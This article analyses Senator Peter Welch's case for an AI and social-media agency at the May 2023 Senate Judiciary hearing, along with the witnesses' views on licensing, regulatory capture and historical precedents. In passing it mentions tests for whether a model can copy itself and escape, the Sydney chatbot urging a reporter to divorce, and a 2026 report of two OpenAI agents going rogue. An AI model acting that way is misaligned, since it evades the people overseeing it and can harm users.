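# Peter Welch's statements at the 2023 Senate Judiciary hearings on AI oversight

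## The May 2023 hearing and the debate on an agency before Welch spoke

Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, served in the House of Representatives from 2007 until he moved to the Senate in January 2023. On 16 May 2023, he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress cannot keep up with technology and needs an agency for social media and artificial intelligence. He then asked three witnesses what could go wrong with such an agency. Twelve senators had questioned the witnesses before him, and an agency or a license had come up in seven of those exchanges.

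### The hearing and its witnesses

The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the hearing, titled "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence". The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, led the hearing with Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican. Blumenthal called it the first in a series intended to write the rules of AI. He opened by playing a statement that ChatGPT had written, spoken in a voice that software had cloned from his floor speeches. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

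Sam Altman, the best-known witness, was chief executive of OpenAI, which made ChatGPT. Christina Montgomery was IBM's chief privacy and trust officer and chaired its AI ethics board. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, had founded AI companies and long criticized the field's claims.

All three wanted regulation, but their opening statements asked for different things. Altman suggested that the government might combine testing with licensing for models above some threshold of capability. Under licensing, a developer needs government permission to build or release certain systems, and the government can withdraw it. Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", IBM's name for regulating particular uses of AI according to their risk rather than the technology itself. She wanted the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, a clear definition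 of those uses, disclosure whenever a person is dealing with an AI system, and impact assessments for high-risk uses. Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine systems before wide release, somewhat as in a clinical trial, and thought the world might eventually need a neutral international body for AI safety modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. He did not mention an American agency until a senator asked.

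### Welch's attendance in May and afterwards

Welch belonged to the full Judiciary Committee but not to Blumenthal's subcommittee. The committee's attendance list puts him under "Also present", along with Dick Durbin, the full committee's chair, Lindsey Graham, its senior Republican, and Cory Booker. Blumenthal called on him last of thirteen in the first round. Durbin, Blumenthal, John Kennedy and Thom Tillis later sent the witnesses written questions, but the published list has none from Welch. All his questions to these witnesses on the record therefore came in a single turn, nominally seven minutes long.

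The May hearing is also Welch's only confirmed appearance at the committee's AI hearings that year. Blumenthal's series continued on 25 July, with Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024) does not list Welch as present that day and contains no remarks by him. He therefore seems to have missed Blumenthal's announcement that he, too, had concluded that some kind of regulatory agency was necessary. On 12 September, witnesses from Microsoft and Nvidia and a law professor discussed a legislative framework by Blumenthal and Hawley. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025) does not list Welch as present at that hearing either.

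His absence from two other hearings is a little more surprising, because he belonged to the subcommittee that held them. Chris Coons of Delaware chaired the intellectual property subcommittee's hearings on patents on 7 June and on copyright on 12 July. Neither the patent volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024) nor the committee's copyright volume lists Welch as present.

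Jon Ossoff of Georgia presided over the remaining hearing, on 13 June, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's website lists as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023). It is unconfirmed whether Welch attended, so the May hearing was not necessarily the only one at which he spoke.

### Regret over social media

Much of the support for an agency came from a shared sense that Congress had mishandled social media. Blumenthal said so in his opening statement, and Coons later said that Congress must not be as late with generative AI. Marcus told the senators that they had acted too slowly and that bad decisions had become hard to reverse. Durbin said he was not sure he was happy with how online platforms had turned out, and Altman agreed.

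The usual example was Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Durbin described it as a decision to give a young industry breathing space, and said he did not want to repeat the mistake. Graham gave the example of a mother who warns a company three times that other users are bullying her child on its app. The company does nothing, although its terms of use promise to prevent bullying, the child dies by suicide, and the family cannot sue. Altman told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming the law's protection and that AI needed a new approach to liability. Marcus drew a legal distinction between chatbots, which generate content, and platforms, which reproduce it.

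Altman himself raised one of the analogy's limits. He told Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota that AI "is not social media" and needs a different response. He argued that a person uses ChatGPT alone and can check or discard what it writes, and that false material does its damage once it spreads through other channels. The distinction is fair, though convenient for OpenAI. It is also an argument against treating the two industries as one regulatory problem, which an agency covering both would have to do.

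In his opening remarks, Durbin had offered a less flattering explanation of the failure. He said that Congress is not designed to deal with innovation and rapid change, and that the Senate in particular exists to slow things down. If he was right, better intentions alone would not prevent a second failure.

### The agency question, from Durbin to Booker

Durbin was the first to ask about an agency directly, when he asked which existing part of the government could respond to the dangers the witnesses had described. Marcus answered that many agencies could respond in some ways, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, but that the country probably needed "a Cabinet-level organization". He argued that the risks are numerous, that there is a lot of information to keep up with, and that separate agencies would struggle to supply the necessary technical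 expertise and coordination. He conceded that a full-time agency would not fully solve the problem of a fast-changing technology.

"Cabinet-level" suggests a department that answers to the President through its secretary. An independent commission, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, has several members with fixed terms and is supposed to stand at some distance from the White House. Nobody followed up on this difference. Durbin then pointed out that an American agency would have no power over foreign developers, and Marcus and Altman both said they favored some international body as well. Altman thought the United States should act first and could then use its hold over the chip supply chain to get other countries to follow.

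Graham raised the idea of an agency far more directly. He named three tested ways of protecting consumers: statutes, lawsuits and agencies. For AI, he said, the statutes did not exist. Lawsuits might be available, though they had not been against social media. When he asked Altman whether a person harmed by ChatGPT could sue under current law, Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise. That left agencies, and Graham gave nuclear power as an example. Builders need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also governs how they build a plant. Graham asked whether AI tools should need a license too, and Altman said yes, adding that OpenAI had been calling for it. Graham then asked whether the best method would be an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress." Altman said he would be enthusiastic about that, and Marcus said "Absolutely."

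Montgomery was the first to disagree. She said she had "some nuances" and wanted to build on what was already in place. When Graham pressed her on whether an agency should regulate the technology, she said, "I don't think so," and began to talk about the issues involved, but he cut her off. Asked about licenses, she conceded that some tools might need one. Graham summed up her position as IBM saying that no agency was necessary, and told her he could not understand how she could hold that view of perhaps the most transformative technology ever. He then went back to Altman, who agreed that the agency should be able to put a company out of business by taking away its license.

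Graham's yes-or-no questioning was an effective way to get the witnesses' positions on the record, but their answers are weak evidence of what they had thought through. The two who said yes did not have to explain which systems would need a license or who would decide.

Montgomery gave her reasons a few minutes later, when Coons asked whether the European Union's risk-based approach was the right one. She endorsed it and then returned, unprompted, to the agency. She said that there were already real risks, that existing regulators had said they could act within their own fields, and that she did not want to slow them down. This argument is about timing, and Congress could meet it by letting those regulators carry on while it set up a new agency. Coons objected that the existing regulators lacked both money and legal powers. Montgomery agreed, answering "Absolutely" and then "Correct," although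 her alternative to a new agency depended on them.

Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, approached the question as a skeptic. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress do not understand AI, that they may regulate it badly anyway, and that some part of the AI community could get everyone killed. He then asked what two or three reforms each of them would make as king or queen for a day. Montgomery talked about transparency, impact assessments and a definition of the highest-risk uses. The other two witnesses gave lists that are easier to compare.

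| | Marcus | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| First | A safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives drugs | A new agency that licenses work above a certain scale of capability and can revoke the license |
| Second | A nimble agency that monitors products after release and can recall them | Safety standards with specific tests, for example of whether a model can copy itself and escape |
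| Third | Research funding for safer and more trustworthy AI | Audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency |

The lists overlap a good deal, but the proposals differ in what would trigger oversight. Marcus's review would depend on how many people a product reached (his example was 100 million), while Altman's license would depend on how powerful a model was. A mediocre chatbot with an enormous audience would need Marcus's review but might never need Altman's license. A very capable model could need the license while still inside a laboratory, long before the public used it.

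Kennedy then asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman drew laughter by saying he loved his current job, then offered to send recommendations of people who were qualified. The offer deserved more attention, since the head of a company was offering names for the body that would license that company. Kennedy next asked whether Altman made a lot of money. Nobody had yet used the term "regulatory capture", which describes a regulator that ends up serving the companies it should oversee.

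Mazie Hirono of Hawaii was the first Democrat to openly doubt that licensing would work. She could not picture a scheme that covered something so vast. Altman replied that licensing is "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broadly human-level abilities. This narrowed his earlier answer to Graham, who had asked about "these tools you're creating" and received an unqualified yes. Together, the two answers suggest that Altman favored an agency whose licensing powers would not cover ChatGPT as it existed in May 2023.

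Marcus told Hirono that he leaned toward the FDA model, in which a developer has to make a safety case arguing that the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists check it. His example was Auto-GPT, open-source software that let a language model act on the internet. Hirono also pointed out that Montgomery's approach was weak because the same tool can be used to write a joke or commit election fraud, which makes it hard to sort systems by use in advance. Her time ran out before Montgomery could answer.

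Ossoff asked what exactly a law would regulate, a question Graham had skipped. Altman said the easiest threshold to set is the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though the number would have to change as algorithms become more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which is more accurate but harder to write down. Pressed for examples, he named the ability to manipulate a person's behavior or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. He said less capable models, open-source projects and start-ups should face lighter rules. The first example fits poorly with his answer to Hirono, because he had already told Hawley that such models' ability to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, with an election only a year away.

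Booker, who spoke just before Welch and had been conferring with him during the hearing, mentioned that Welch and Michael Bennet of Colorado had a bill in this area. He compared AI with the automobile, which several federal agencies regulate, and offered Montgomery a compromise in which Congress could use existing regulators and also create something specific and nimble. When he asked whether she could imagine the need for that, she said, "Oh, absolutely. Yes." He then asked whether she would encourage Congress, and Welch, to work out the right agency. She became careful again, saying she would encourage Congress to understand the technology and its emerging risks and to have the skills and resources to regulate its uses, and she ended with "So, yes."

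Montgomery's no to Graham and yes to Booker that same morning were not a clear reversal, because the senators asked different questions. Graham asked about an agency to regulate the technology, and Booker asked about adding to the existing regulators. Montgomery accompanied her final yes with a sentence that did not mention a new agency and kept IBM's emphasis on uses of AI. She had stopped opposing the idea but had not clearly supported it.

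Booker also asked Marcus to be as specific as possible about forming an agency. Marcus suggested bringing together, very quickly, people who know the history of agencies and how to grow them. He had told Hirono twice that he was not an expert on the subject.

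## Welch's case for a new agency

Welch began by saying that his colleagues had already asked all his questions, and that he would offer a takeaway instead. He numbered his first three points, so the argument is easy to follow in the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript:

1. AI is an extraordinary technology that "everyone says" could be as transformative as the printing press.
2. Nobody knows what will happen, but bad actors will exploit AI if there are no rules.
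3. It is "impossible for Congress to keep up with the speed of technology."

Welch concluded that "we absolutely have to have an agency", with a scope that Congress would define. He said that without an agency to address social media and AI, the country would be nearly defenseless and "the bad stuff will come."

Welch borrowed the comparison with printing, and it shows only that the stakes are high. Hawley had asked in his opening statement whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb, and Altman had hoped for "a printing press moment." The danger from bad actors is a reason to have rules, but Congress could write them itself unless it is too slow. Most of the case for an agency therefore rests on what Welch said about Congress, which he presented as a lesson from serving in both chambers.

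### The harms he named

Welch listed six concerns that people had raised about social media and were now raising about AI: privacy, bias, intellectual property, disinformation, economic transformation and safety. He considered disinformation in many ways the biggest threat because it "goes to the core of our capacity for self-governing."

He did not elaborate, but he probably meant that disinformation makes the other five problems harder to fix. People whose data leaks, or whose songs a company copies, can turn to a court, a regulator or a member of Congress. In a democracy, those remedies ultimately depend on voters who know roughly what is going on and can punish officials who do nothing, and disinformation makes voters less able to do either.

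Welch had heard examples that morning. Klobuchar described asking ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota. The tweet directed voters to a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street. Marcus passed on a lawyer's report that defendants were starting to dismiss legitimate evidence as fabricated. Blumenthal ranked the dangers differently from Welch, calling the loss of jobs his "biggest nightmare."

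Welch put disinformation first but did not address how the First Amendment would limit an agency's response to it. The amendment protects much false political speech, so a federal agency would have less freedom to act against disinformation than against, say, the misuse of personal data. It could perhaps require labels on AI-generated images, which Altman told Hirono would be a great policy, but it could hardly decide which political claims Americans may publish.

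Disinformation is the best reason for having one agency regulate both social media and AI. As Altman had told Klobuchar, text from ChatGPT can spread through social media. A single regulator could trace a fake from the model that generated it to the platform that showed it to millions of people. The argument is weaker for other harms, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice, which may never leave a private conversation.

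Welch's list does not explicitly mention loss of human control over AI, though "safety concerns" might include it. The danger he described came from people misusing the technology. He said he had sat through the entire hearing, so he had heard Blumenthal quote Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

The omission matters because the two dangers call for different kinds of regulator. An agency meant to limit misuse would mainly watch products and their users, while one meant to prevent a loss of control would have to inspect powerful models in the laboratory before release. Altman had told Hirono that he wanted licensing for systems far more capable than those of 2023, so he and Welch may have agreed on creating an agency but not on what it should do.

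### Railroads and Wall Street

Welch offered two precedents. He said Congress had established an independent commission when railroads "were running rampant over the interest of farmers", and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when Wall Street had no rules. "I think we're at that point now," he said.

He also said that two of the three witnesses wanted "an independent commission," which was a generous paraphrase. Altman had asked for "a new agency" and Marcus for "a Cabinet-level organization," and neither had said it should be independent of the President. A few sentences later Welch said, more accurately, that two of the three wanted an agency.

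The railroad body was the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887. The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* supports Welch's account of its origins. Railroads had local monopolies and gave rebates to large shippers. This hurt farmers, who shipped too little to qualify. State regulation had worked badly, and in 1886 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law against discriminatory rates. The 1887 federal act required reasonable rates and made railroads the first industry subject to federal regulation.

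To keep the commission independent, Congress gave its five commissioners staggered six-year terms, allowed no more than three from one party, and barred them from working for a railroad or owning its stock. Later agencies copied much of this design, including Welch's second precedent, the SEC, in 1934.

The ICC's later record supports Welch's case less well. According to the National Archives, the 1887 law "was not very effective", and some of its terms contradicted one another. In *The Marasmus of the ICC* (marasmus is a gradual wasting away), the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1952) wrote that farmers and commercial shippers secured the commission's creation, but the railroads and the courts severely hampered it for two decades. Its best decade came after Congress gave it the power to set maximum rates in 1906.

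After the First World War, the commission's original supporters drifted away. Shippers lost interest once it had ended the worst discrimination, and farmers lost political influence as the country became more urban. The commission still needed allies to protect its budget and powers, so it turned increasingly to the railroads' managers. By the 1930s the industry was warmly praising the commission.

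This is a standard example of regulatory capture, and it did not require bribery. Huntington noted the commission's "enviable reputation for honesty". The ban on owning railroad stock did not reduce the commission's need for political support.

Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who became Attorney General, predicted something like this in a letter in the early 1890s. He wrote that the commission would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people", protecting the companies from hasty and hostile laws. The New York Review of Books cited the letter in an essay about critics on the left who, like free-market economists, believed that regulation often serves the regulated. Some of these critics thought it had done so from the start. Huntington's version is less damaging to Welch's case, because in it the commission at least began on the farmers' side.

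Huntington also complained that the ICC remained primarily "a 'railroad' agency" while trucks and aircraft were transforming transportation, and that it was losing its leadership to bodies that responded better to change. This complaint is more awkward for Welch than the one about capture, because he wanted an agency to keep up with technology when Congress could not, and his own example eventually failed to do so. Congress removed many of the commission's powers in the 1970s and 1980s and abolished it in 1995. The House approved the abolition bill by 417 votes to 8.

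Not all historians accept the usual account of regulatory capture. Novak (2014), in *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture*, wrote that the idea had dominated discussion of economic regulation for more than two generations. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* reports his view that the theorists of the 1970s "went somewhat astray" by blaming flawed economic thinking for decisions that favored established companies, when those decisions could be deliberate and legitimate political choices.

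The ICC's history gives this view some support. In 1920 Congress ordered the commission to set rates that would earn the railroad industry a fair return. A regulator that helps an industry because the law requires it to is not captured in any simple sense, although the industry may well have influenced the law.

The railroad analogy still supports only a fairly modest conclusion. A commission can curb serious abuses if Congress gives it real powers, as the decade after 1906 showed, but formal independence will not keep it vigorous once the public stops paying attention.

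The SEC is a better precedent in some ways, because it still exists and its history bears on whether Congress should create a new agency or strengthen an old one. Congress passed the first major federal securities law in 1933 and had the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce it. A year later, Congress moved the work to the new, specialized SEC. But the SEC's record is mixed. It missed Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud for years despite repeated warnings. Later in the hearing, Blumenthal included it among the agencies for which he could think of five failures for every success.

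Both precedents also began with a narrower task than Welch's agency would have. The ICC regulated railroad rates, and the SEC's early work centered on honest disclosure and fair dealing in securities. Welch named six harms in two industries, and some of them, such as economic transformation, are not offenses that a company commits. He said Congress would have to define and limit the commission's work, which would be a large part of creating the agency because his list is so broad.

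### Cumbersome rules and American rules

Welch called it a "legitimate concern" that regulation can get in the way, become too cumbersome and do harm. This concern led him to ask about the perils of an agency.

Welch cited a Republican, J.D. Vance, then a senator from Ohio, to show that regulation can also do good. Vance and his Democratic colleague Sherrod Brown had introduced a rail safety bill after a freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. Welch recalled Vance acknowledging, when senators considered the bill, that government can use its regulatory authority for good. Welch was probably trying to reassure Republicans, whom he mentioned again a moment later.

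The railroad example was politically clever, but it complicates his argument. Railroads already had a federal safety regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, yet senators still thought they needed a new statute after the derailment. An agency can reduce how often Congress has to legislate about an industry, but Congress will still have to return to the subject.

Welch also wanted American rules before international ones. When Altman said that America had to keep leading, Welch agreed and said he would be "much more confident if we had our agency" than if the country relied on international discussions. He accepted international rules as an eventual goal but thought it would probably be more effective for the United States to lead, with rules "that work for us." Altman replied that there was a way to do both.

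Welch's plan for America to set its own rules before negotiating with other countries has some merit, because a country with working rules and an expert regulator has more to offer in negotiations than one with neither. But if Congress is as slow as Welch said, the plan may leave other governments to write the early rules. Blumenthal had already pointed out that the European Parliament was working on an AI Act and that Europe was ahead on social media.

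### From a slow Congress to a new agency

Welch did not distinguish between two reasons Congress can be slow. It may lack the time and expertise to keep revising technical rules, or its members may be unable to agree on a law at all. An agency is a good remedy for a lack of expertise, but it does not help when members cannot agree, because Congress has to pass a law to create the agency.

Much of the evidence at the hearing was about Congress's failure to agree. Durbin said that the abuse of children on social media had gone almost two decades without attention before the Judiciary Committee unanimously approved four bills the previous week. Blackburn said that Congress had never set a national standard for online privacy, and Coons said it had failed on data privacy even though industry was asking for rules. Durbin also doubted that Congress had enough expertise to respond to AI, and Coons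 said it had struggled even to understand the technology behind social media. An agency could help with expertise, but Congress would first have to agree to pass Welch's bill.

Congress would also have to keep funding the agency. Soon after Welch finished, Blumenthal said that Congress could create ten new agencies, but that the companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had enough money and scientific expertise. Without proper funding, the agency would lose the expertise that was supposed to be its main advantage over Congress.

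Hawley was skeptical for a different reason. He said agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, so Congress should instead let people harmed by AI sue the companies. Marcus objected that litigation would be too slow for many of the problems. When Hawley asked whether it would be slower than Congress, Marcus said in some ways it would, since a case can take a decade or more. Lawsuits could work alongside an agency, and Marcus did not want to rule them out. But Hawley's proposal shows that a slow legislature can delegate to courts as well as to regulators.

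Even if Congress should delegate to regulators, it could use existing ones, as Montgomery wanted. Coons objected that they lacked money and legal powers, but Congress would have to give a new agency both as well. Welch did not mention existing regulators as an alternative.

His best reply would be that if Congress gets only one chance in a generation to legislate, it makes sense to use it to create an agency that can keep working afterwards. Passing one difficult law is easier than passing a new one each time AI changes. The founding statute can set broad goals and leave the details to the agency, which can then issue and revise rules without waiting for another vote. The law firm Pillsbury, summarizing the case that Altman and Marcus had made, wrote that expert staff could respond to changes in the technology in a way that legislation alone could not.

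This is a strong argument for delegation if the founding statute is well written. For its first 19 years, the ICC lacked clear authority to set maximum rates, and it could not regulate trucks until Congress passed another law in 1935. An AI law that left out a crucial power, or defined AI too narrowly, could cause similar delays.

The reply is a weaker argument for making the agency new. A single statute could just as well give the FTC broader powers, more money and several hundred engineers. To justify a new body, Welch would need something like Marcus's argument to Durbin that separate agencies are hard to coordinate. A new agency would also focus mainly on AI and digital platforms, whereas the FTC has to watch the rest of the economy too. But the FTC already has investigators, lawyers and some experience with technology companies, while a new commission would spend its first years hiring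 staff.

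## How Altman, Marcus and Montgomery answered

Welch phrased his question as if Congress had already decided to create an agency. He said that two of the three witnesses wanted one, and asked what perils Congress would have to keep in mind to make sure that privacy, intellectual property and the other interests on his list were "the winners and not the losers."

Welch was right to count only Altman and Marcus as supporters. Both had told Graham yes without conditions, while Montgomery had told him no. Montgomery did tell Booker "So, yes" minutes before Welch spoke, but she hedged that answer too heavily to count as a third supporter.

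### The perils they named

Altman began by saying that America had to keep leading in AI. Welch steered him back to the perils, and Altman replied that this was one of them. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he said the danger was that an agency might slow American industry "in such a way that China or somebody else makes faster progress."

An American regulator can delay American models but has no power over Chinese ones. If approval takes six months and the best Chinese laboratory is six months behind, the delay eliminates the American lead, and customers abroad may turn to systems that the US government cannot regulate. The size of the problem depends on the length of the delay and the size of the lead, and Altman estimated neither. Later in the hearing, he told Hawley that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it. He offered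 this as evidence of care and did not suggest that China had gained from it.

During a later argument about whether to pause AI development, Marcus made a distinction that partly answers this worry. He said the country needs research to keep pace with foreign rivals, but that doing research is different from releasing a product on a massive scale. A company could release a system to one million or ten million people and find its faults before 100 million were using it. Requiring gradual releases would slow American sales more than American research, although sales fund much of that research.

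The second peril Altman named was a burden that "a company like us could handle" but a smaller one could not. Many compliance costs, such as those of a safety test or a legal filing, are about the same whether the developer has ten employees or a thousand. OpenAI can spread them over millions of customers, but an open-source project that gives its model away may have no income to pay them. Altman wanted the pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, but he did not want to exempt everyone else, because a smaller model can still do great harm.

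Both of these perils are harms to industry. Altman's answer was relevant, since Welch had mentioned cumbersome regulation, but he did not say how an agency might fail to protect privacy or elections.

Marcus came closer to that. He said he agreed with everything Altman had said and added "regulatory capture", a term no one had yet used at the hearing. He described a regulator that appears to act while nothing really happens, which he compared to greenwashing. He also said its rules could be so burdensome that only the big players can comply.

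Marcus and Altman both worried that regulation would shut out small competitors. Altman described this as an accident of bad drafting, while Marcus described it as something that benefits large companies, which gives them a reason to ask for burdensome rules and defend them afterwards. That makes the problem much harder to correct. The railroad commission took decades to become dependent on the industry it regulated. An AI agency could become dependent sooner, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them.

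Marcus did not apply the point to Altman, who was sitting next to him and had asked for a licensing agency that morning. He later said that Altman's sincerity about the dangers was apparent in person in a way that it was not on television. But regulatory capture can happen even when executives are sincere, and Marcus told Booker that other people can buy a company like OpenAI and do what they like with it.

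Montgomery cited "the risk of not holding companies accountable for the harms that they're causing today." Welch took her to mean that AI companies should not get liability protection like Section 230. She added that companies should be held accountable now, "agency or no agency," for AI that spreads misinformation about things like elections.

This warning was about the danger of waiting for an agency more than the danger of having one. Congress might spend years designing a commission, and the commission might spend several more hiring staff and writing rules. If legislators treated the problem as solved in the meantime, companies could go on causing harm without consequences. The warning also suited IBM, which preferred existing regulators.

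Montgomery later told Hawley that "AI is not a shield" and that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring is responsible under current law whether a person or a machine made the decision. That is a good argument for enforcing existing law on credit and jobs. It works less well for her earlier example, election misinformation, because much of it is legal and Congress would probably have to write new rules.

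### The license and the threshold

Welch then returned to Graham's comparison with nuclear power. He said nobody builds a reactor without a license, and nobody should build an AI system without "a license that gets tested independently." Altman called it "a great analogy." Marcus said the country needed checks before and after deployment. Montgomery did not comment, and Welch gave up the rest of his time.

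Marcus's addition mattered because testing before release cannot find every fault. A little later, he gave Booker the example of Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that recommended that a reporter get a divorce. Marcus said he would have temporarily withdrawn it, but Microsoft did not. An agency with authority over products already on the market could have ordered a withdrawal, whereas one that only issued licenses would have finished its work by then.

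Nobody asked whether a license might bring about the perils that the witnesses had just listed. It easily could:

- **Delay.** A developer cannot release a model until the agency decides, so a backlog at the agency holds up every American company in the queue.
- **Exclusion.** Applying costs money, and a start-up has to pay before it has earned anything from the model.
- **Capture.** A license is valuable to the companies that have one, partly because others do not. Its holders have every reason to take an interest in how hard it is to get.
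- **Weaker accountability.** A company can point to its license when someone sues. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that federal approval of a medical device blocks many state-law claims about its safety. Marcus's preferred model was the Food and Drug Administration, which gives that approval.

Nuclear power shows the risk of delay. The United States has completed very few reactors since the 1990s, which critics blame partly on slow, expensive licensing, along with construction costs and cheap gas.

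Welch had spoken of "an AI system" without saying which ones, but Altman's written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), had limited the idea to models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Altman also wrote of "licensing or registration". Registration is potentially much lighter than licensing, because a developer that only has to register tells the government what it is building and doesn't have to wait for permission. He wanted a broad range of experts and organizations to keep the safety standards up to date.

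Computing power is the easier of the two thresholds he had described to Ossoff for a small company to manage. A developer knows before training starts roughly how much computing power a model will need, and a small company usually cannot afford enough to reach the threshold. But computing power is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve.

Altman preferred a licensing threshold based on what a model can do, such as help create biological agents. This threshold is tied directly to the danger, but applying it requires testing the model. A start-up near the threshold would have to pay for testing just to learn whether it needed a license, which would bring back some of the burden Altman wanted to spare it.

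Either threshold would address his second peril fairly well, since most small developers would never need a license. But it would do little about the first, because the models that required a license would be the most advanced American ones, which compete most directly with China's.

A licensing threshold could even make regulatory capture more likely. Altman told Booker that only a small number of companies could build models at the leading edge, and that this had benefits as well as dangers, because the government would have fewer companies to watch closely. He was right, but an agency that licenses five companies also hears mainly from those five. It would struggle to revoke a company's license if millions of people, and perhaps the government itself, depended on that company. Start-ups below the threshold would have little reason to follow the agency's work until they were about to need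 a license.

### Blumenthal's and Hawley's objections

As soon as Welch finished, Blumenthal named lack of money or expertise as a peril, which none of the witnesses had done. He warned that companies would outmaneuver agencies that lacked resources, and he expected the companies' scientists, as well as their models, to outpace the government. He had spent most of his career in enforcement, including 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general.

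This objection makes the dangers the witnesses described look more likely. When a company applies for a license, an agency that cannot test the model itself must either accept the company's own results, which is close to what Marcus feared, or delay the application while it looks for someone who understands the model, which is what Altman feared. Blumenthal said that words such as "licensing" and "new agency" were not enough and that Congress faced hard decisions about how to fit the rules to the risk, but he did not conclude that Congress should drop the idea.

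Hawley, who expected companies to capture any agency, wanted Congress to create a federal right to sue instead. Private individuals could sue, individually or in class actions, over harm from generative AI, such as harm caused by false medical or election information. Altman asked whether people couldn't already sue. Hawley answered that no federal law guaranteed them a day in court.

The proposal has an advantage over an agency because judges hear many kinds of cases and do not depend on AI companies for expertise or political support. Hawley also argued that companies would change their behavior before any verdict, and asked how IBM would like a $100 billion lawsuit.

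Marcus had already objected that litigation is slow, and he also thought it would leave gaps. He said a court can consider a single false statement about a particular person, but the law has no good way to handle wholesale misinformation, where a foreign government might produce billions of false items. He saw gaps in copyright law too, and doubted that anyone knew for certain whether Section 230 covered generative AI. Hawley said Congress could easily settle the Section 230 question by passing a law, and Marcus agreed that this would be an important start.

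Hawley was right about Section 230, but a clearer statute would not solve wholesale misinformation, because each voter's share of the harm is tiny and a foreign government is unlikely to appear in an American court. Lawsuits are also a poor defense against the gravest danger on Altman's list, a model helping someone release a new pathogen, because compensation afterwards is not much use and the developer may be unable to pay it. Courts are better suited to harms with an identifiable victim, such as a patient who follows a chatbot's bad advice.

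Montgomery was closer to Hawley's position than either of the other witnesses was. IBM supported a duty of care, under which a company is liable if it fails to act reasonably. When Blumenthal suggested that this fitted the idea of a private right to sue, Montgomery said, "Yes, that's exactly right." This was her most concrete explanation of how to hold companies accountable without an agency.

### Altman's position since 2023

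It is unconfirmed whether Marcus and Montgomery would give the same answers today. Altman's position has changed more than once.

By March 2025, OpenAI was proposing a "voluntary partnership" between the federal government and the private sector, rather than a license, in its suggestions for President Trump's AI plan (Fortune, 2025). It also warned that China would benefit if American companies had to comply with overly burdensome state laws.

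Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Its chair, Ted Cruz of Texas, asked how harmful it would be for America to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (the full hearing is in Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). As an example of the damage, he told Eric Schmitt of Missouri that when OpenAI launched a major model or feature, it had a sort of in-joke about the product not being available in the European Union, where a long process comes before release. He said users there could end up months behind everyone else.

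Cruz's question was loaded, since few people would defend anything "heavy-handed". But a license is prior approval, and two years earlier Altman had agreed with Graham and Welch that AI needed a license. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, called his testimony "worlds away" from 2023. Altman's argument was the first peril he had named to Welch, but in 2023 he treated it as a risk for Congress to manage while it built an agency. By 2025 he was using it as a reason not to require approval at all.

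He told Hirono that licensing was for future systems, but that does not explain the change. The models were considerably more capable by May 2025, so by his own reasoning the case for a license should have become stronger.

When Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He said some policy was good, but lawmakers could easily overdo it, and experience had made him "more afraid" that they would. He told Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming that he wanted a single light-touch federal framework instead of 50 sets of state rules. He also agreed with Klobuchar that a risk-based approach was best, which was roughly what Montgomery had recommended in 2023 while Altman was asking for an agency.

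In June 2026 Altman still opposed approval before release and was urging lawmakers to reject it, according to people familiar with his message cited in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). He wanted more money for AI testing at the Commerce Department, and more government scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. This partly meets Blumenthal's objection, because the government would get its scientists, but they would have no power to block a model.

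OpenAI published its own plan that week, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The plan would base national rules on recent state laws and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, as the main federal institution for the safety of the most advanced AI. This is again closer to Montgomery's 2023 answer than to Altman's, because it builds on an existing body.

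Altman changed his position again that summer. On 29 July, during a visit to Capitol Hill, he said he supported legislation to slow AI development. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed its approach after two of its AI agents went rogue. In September he said the company would slow down without waiting for Congress, but he insisted that pacing development did not mean stopping it (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026).

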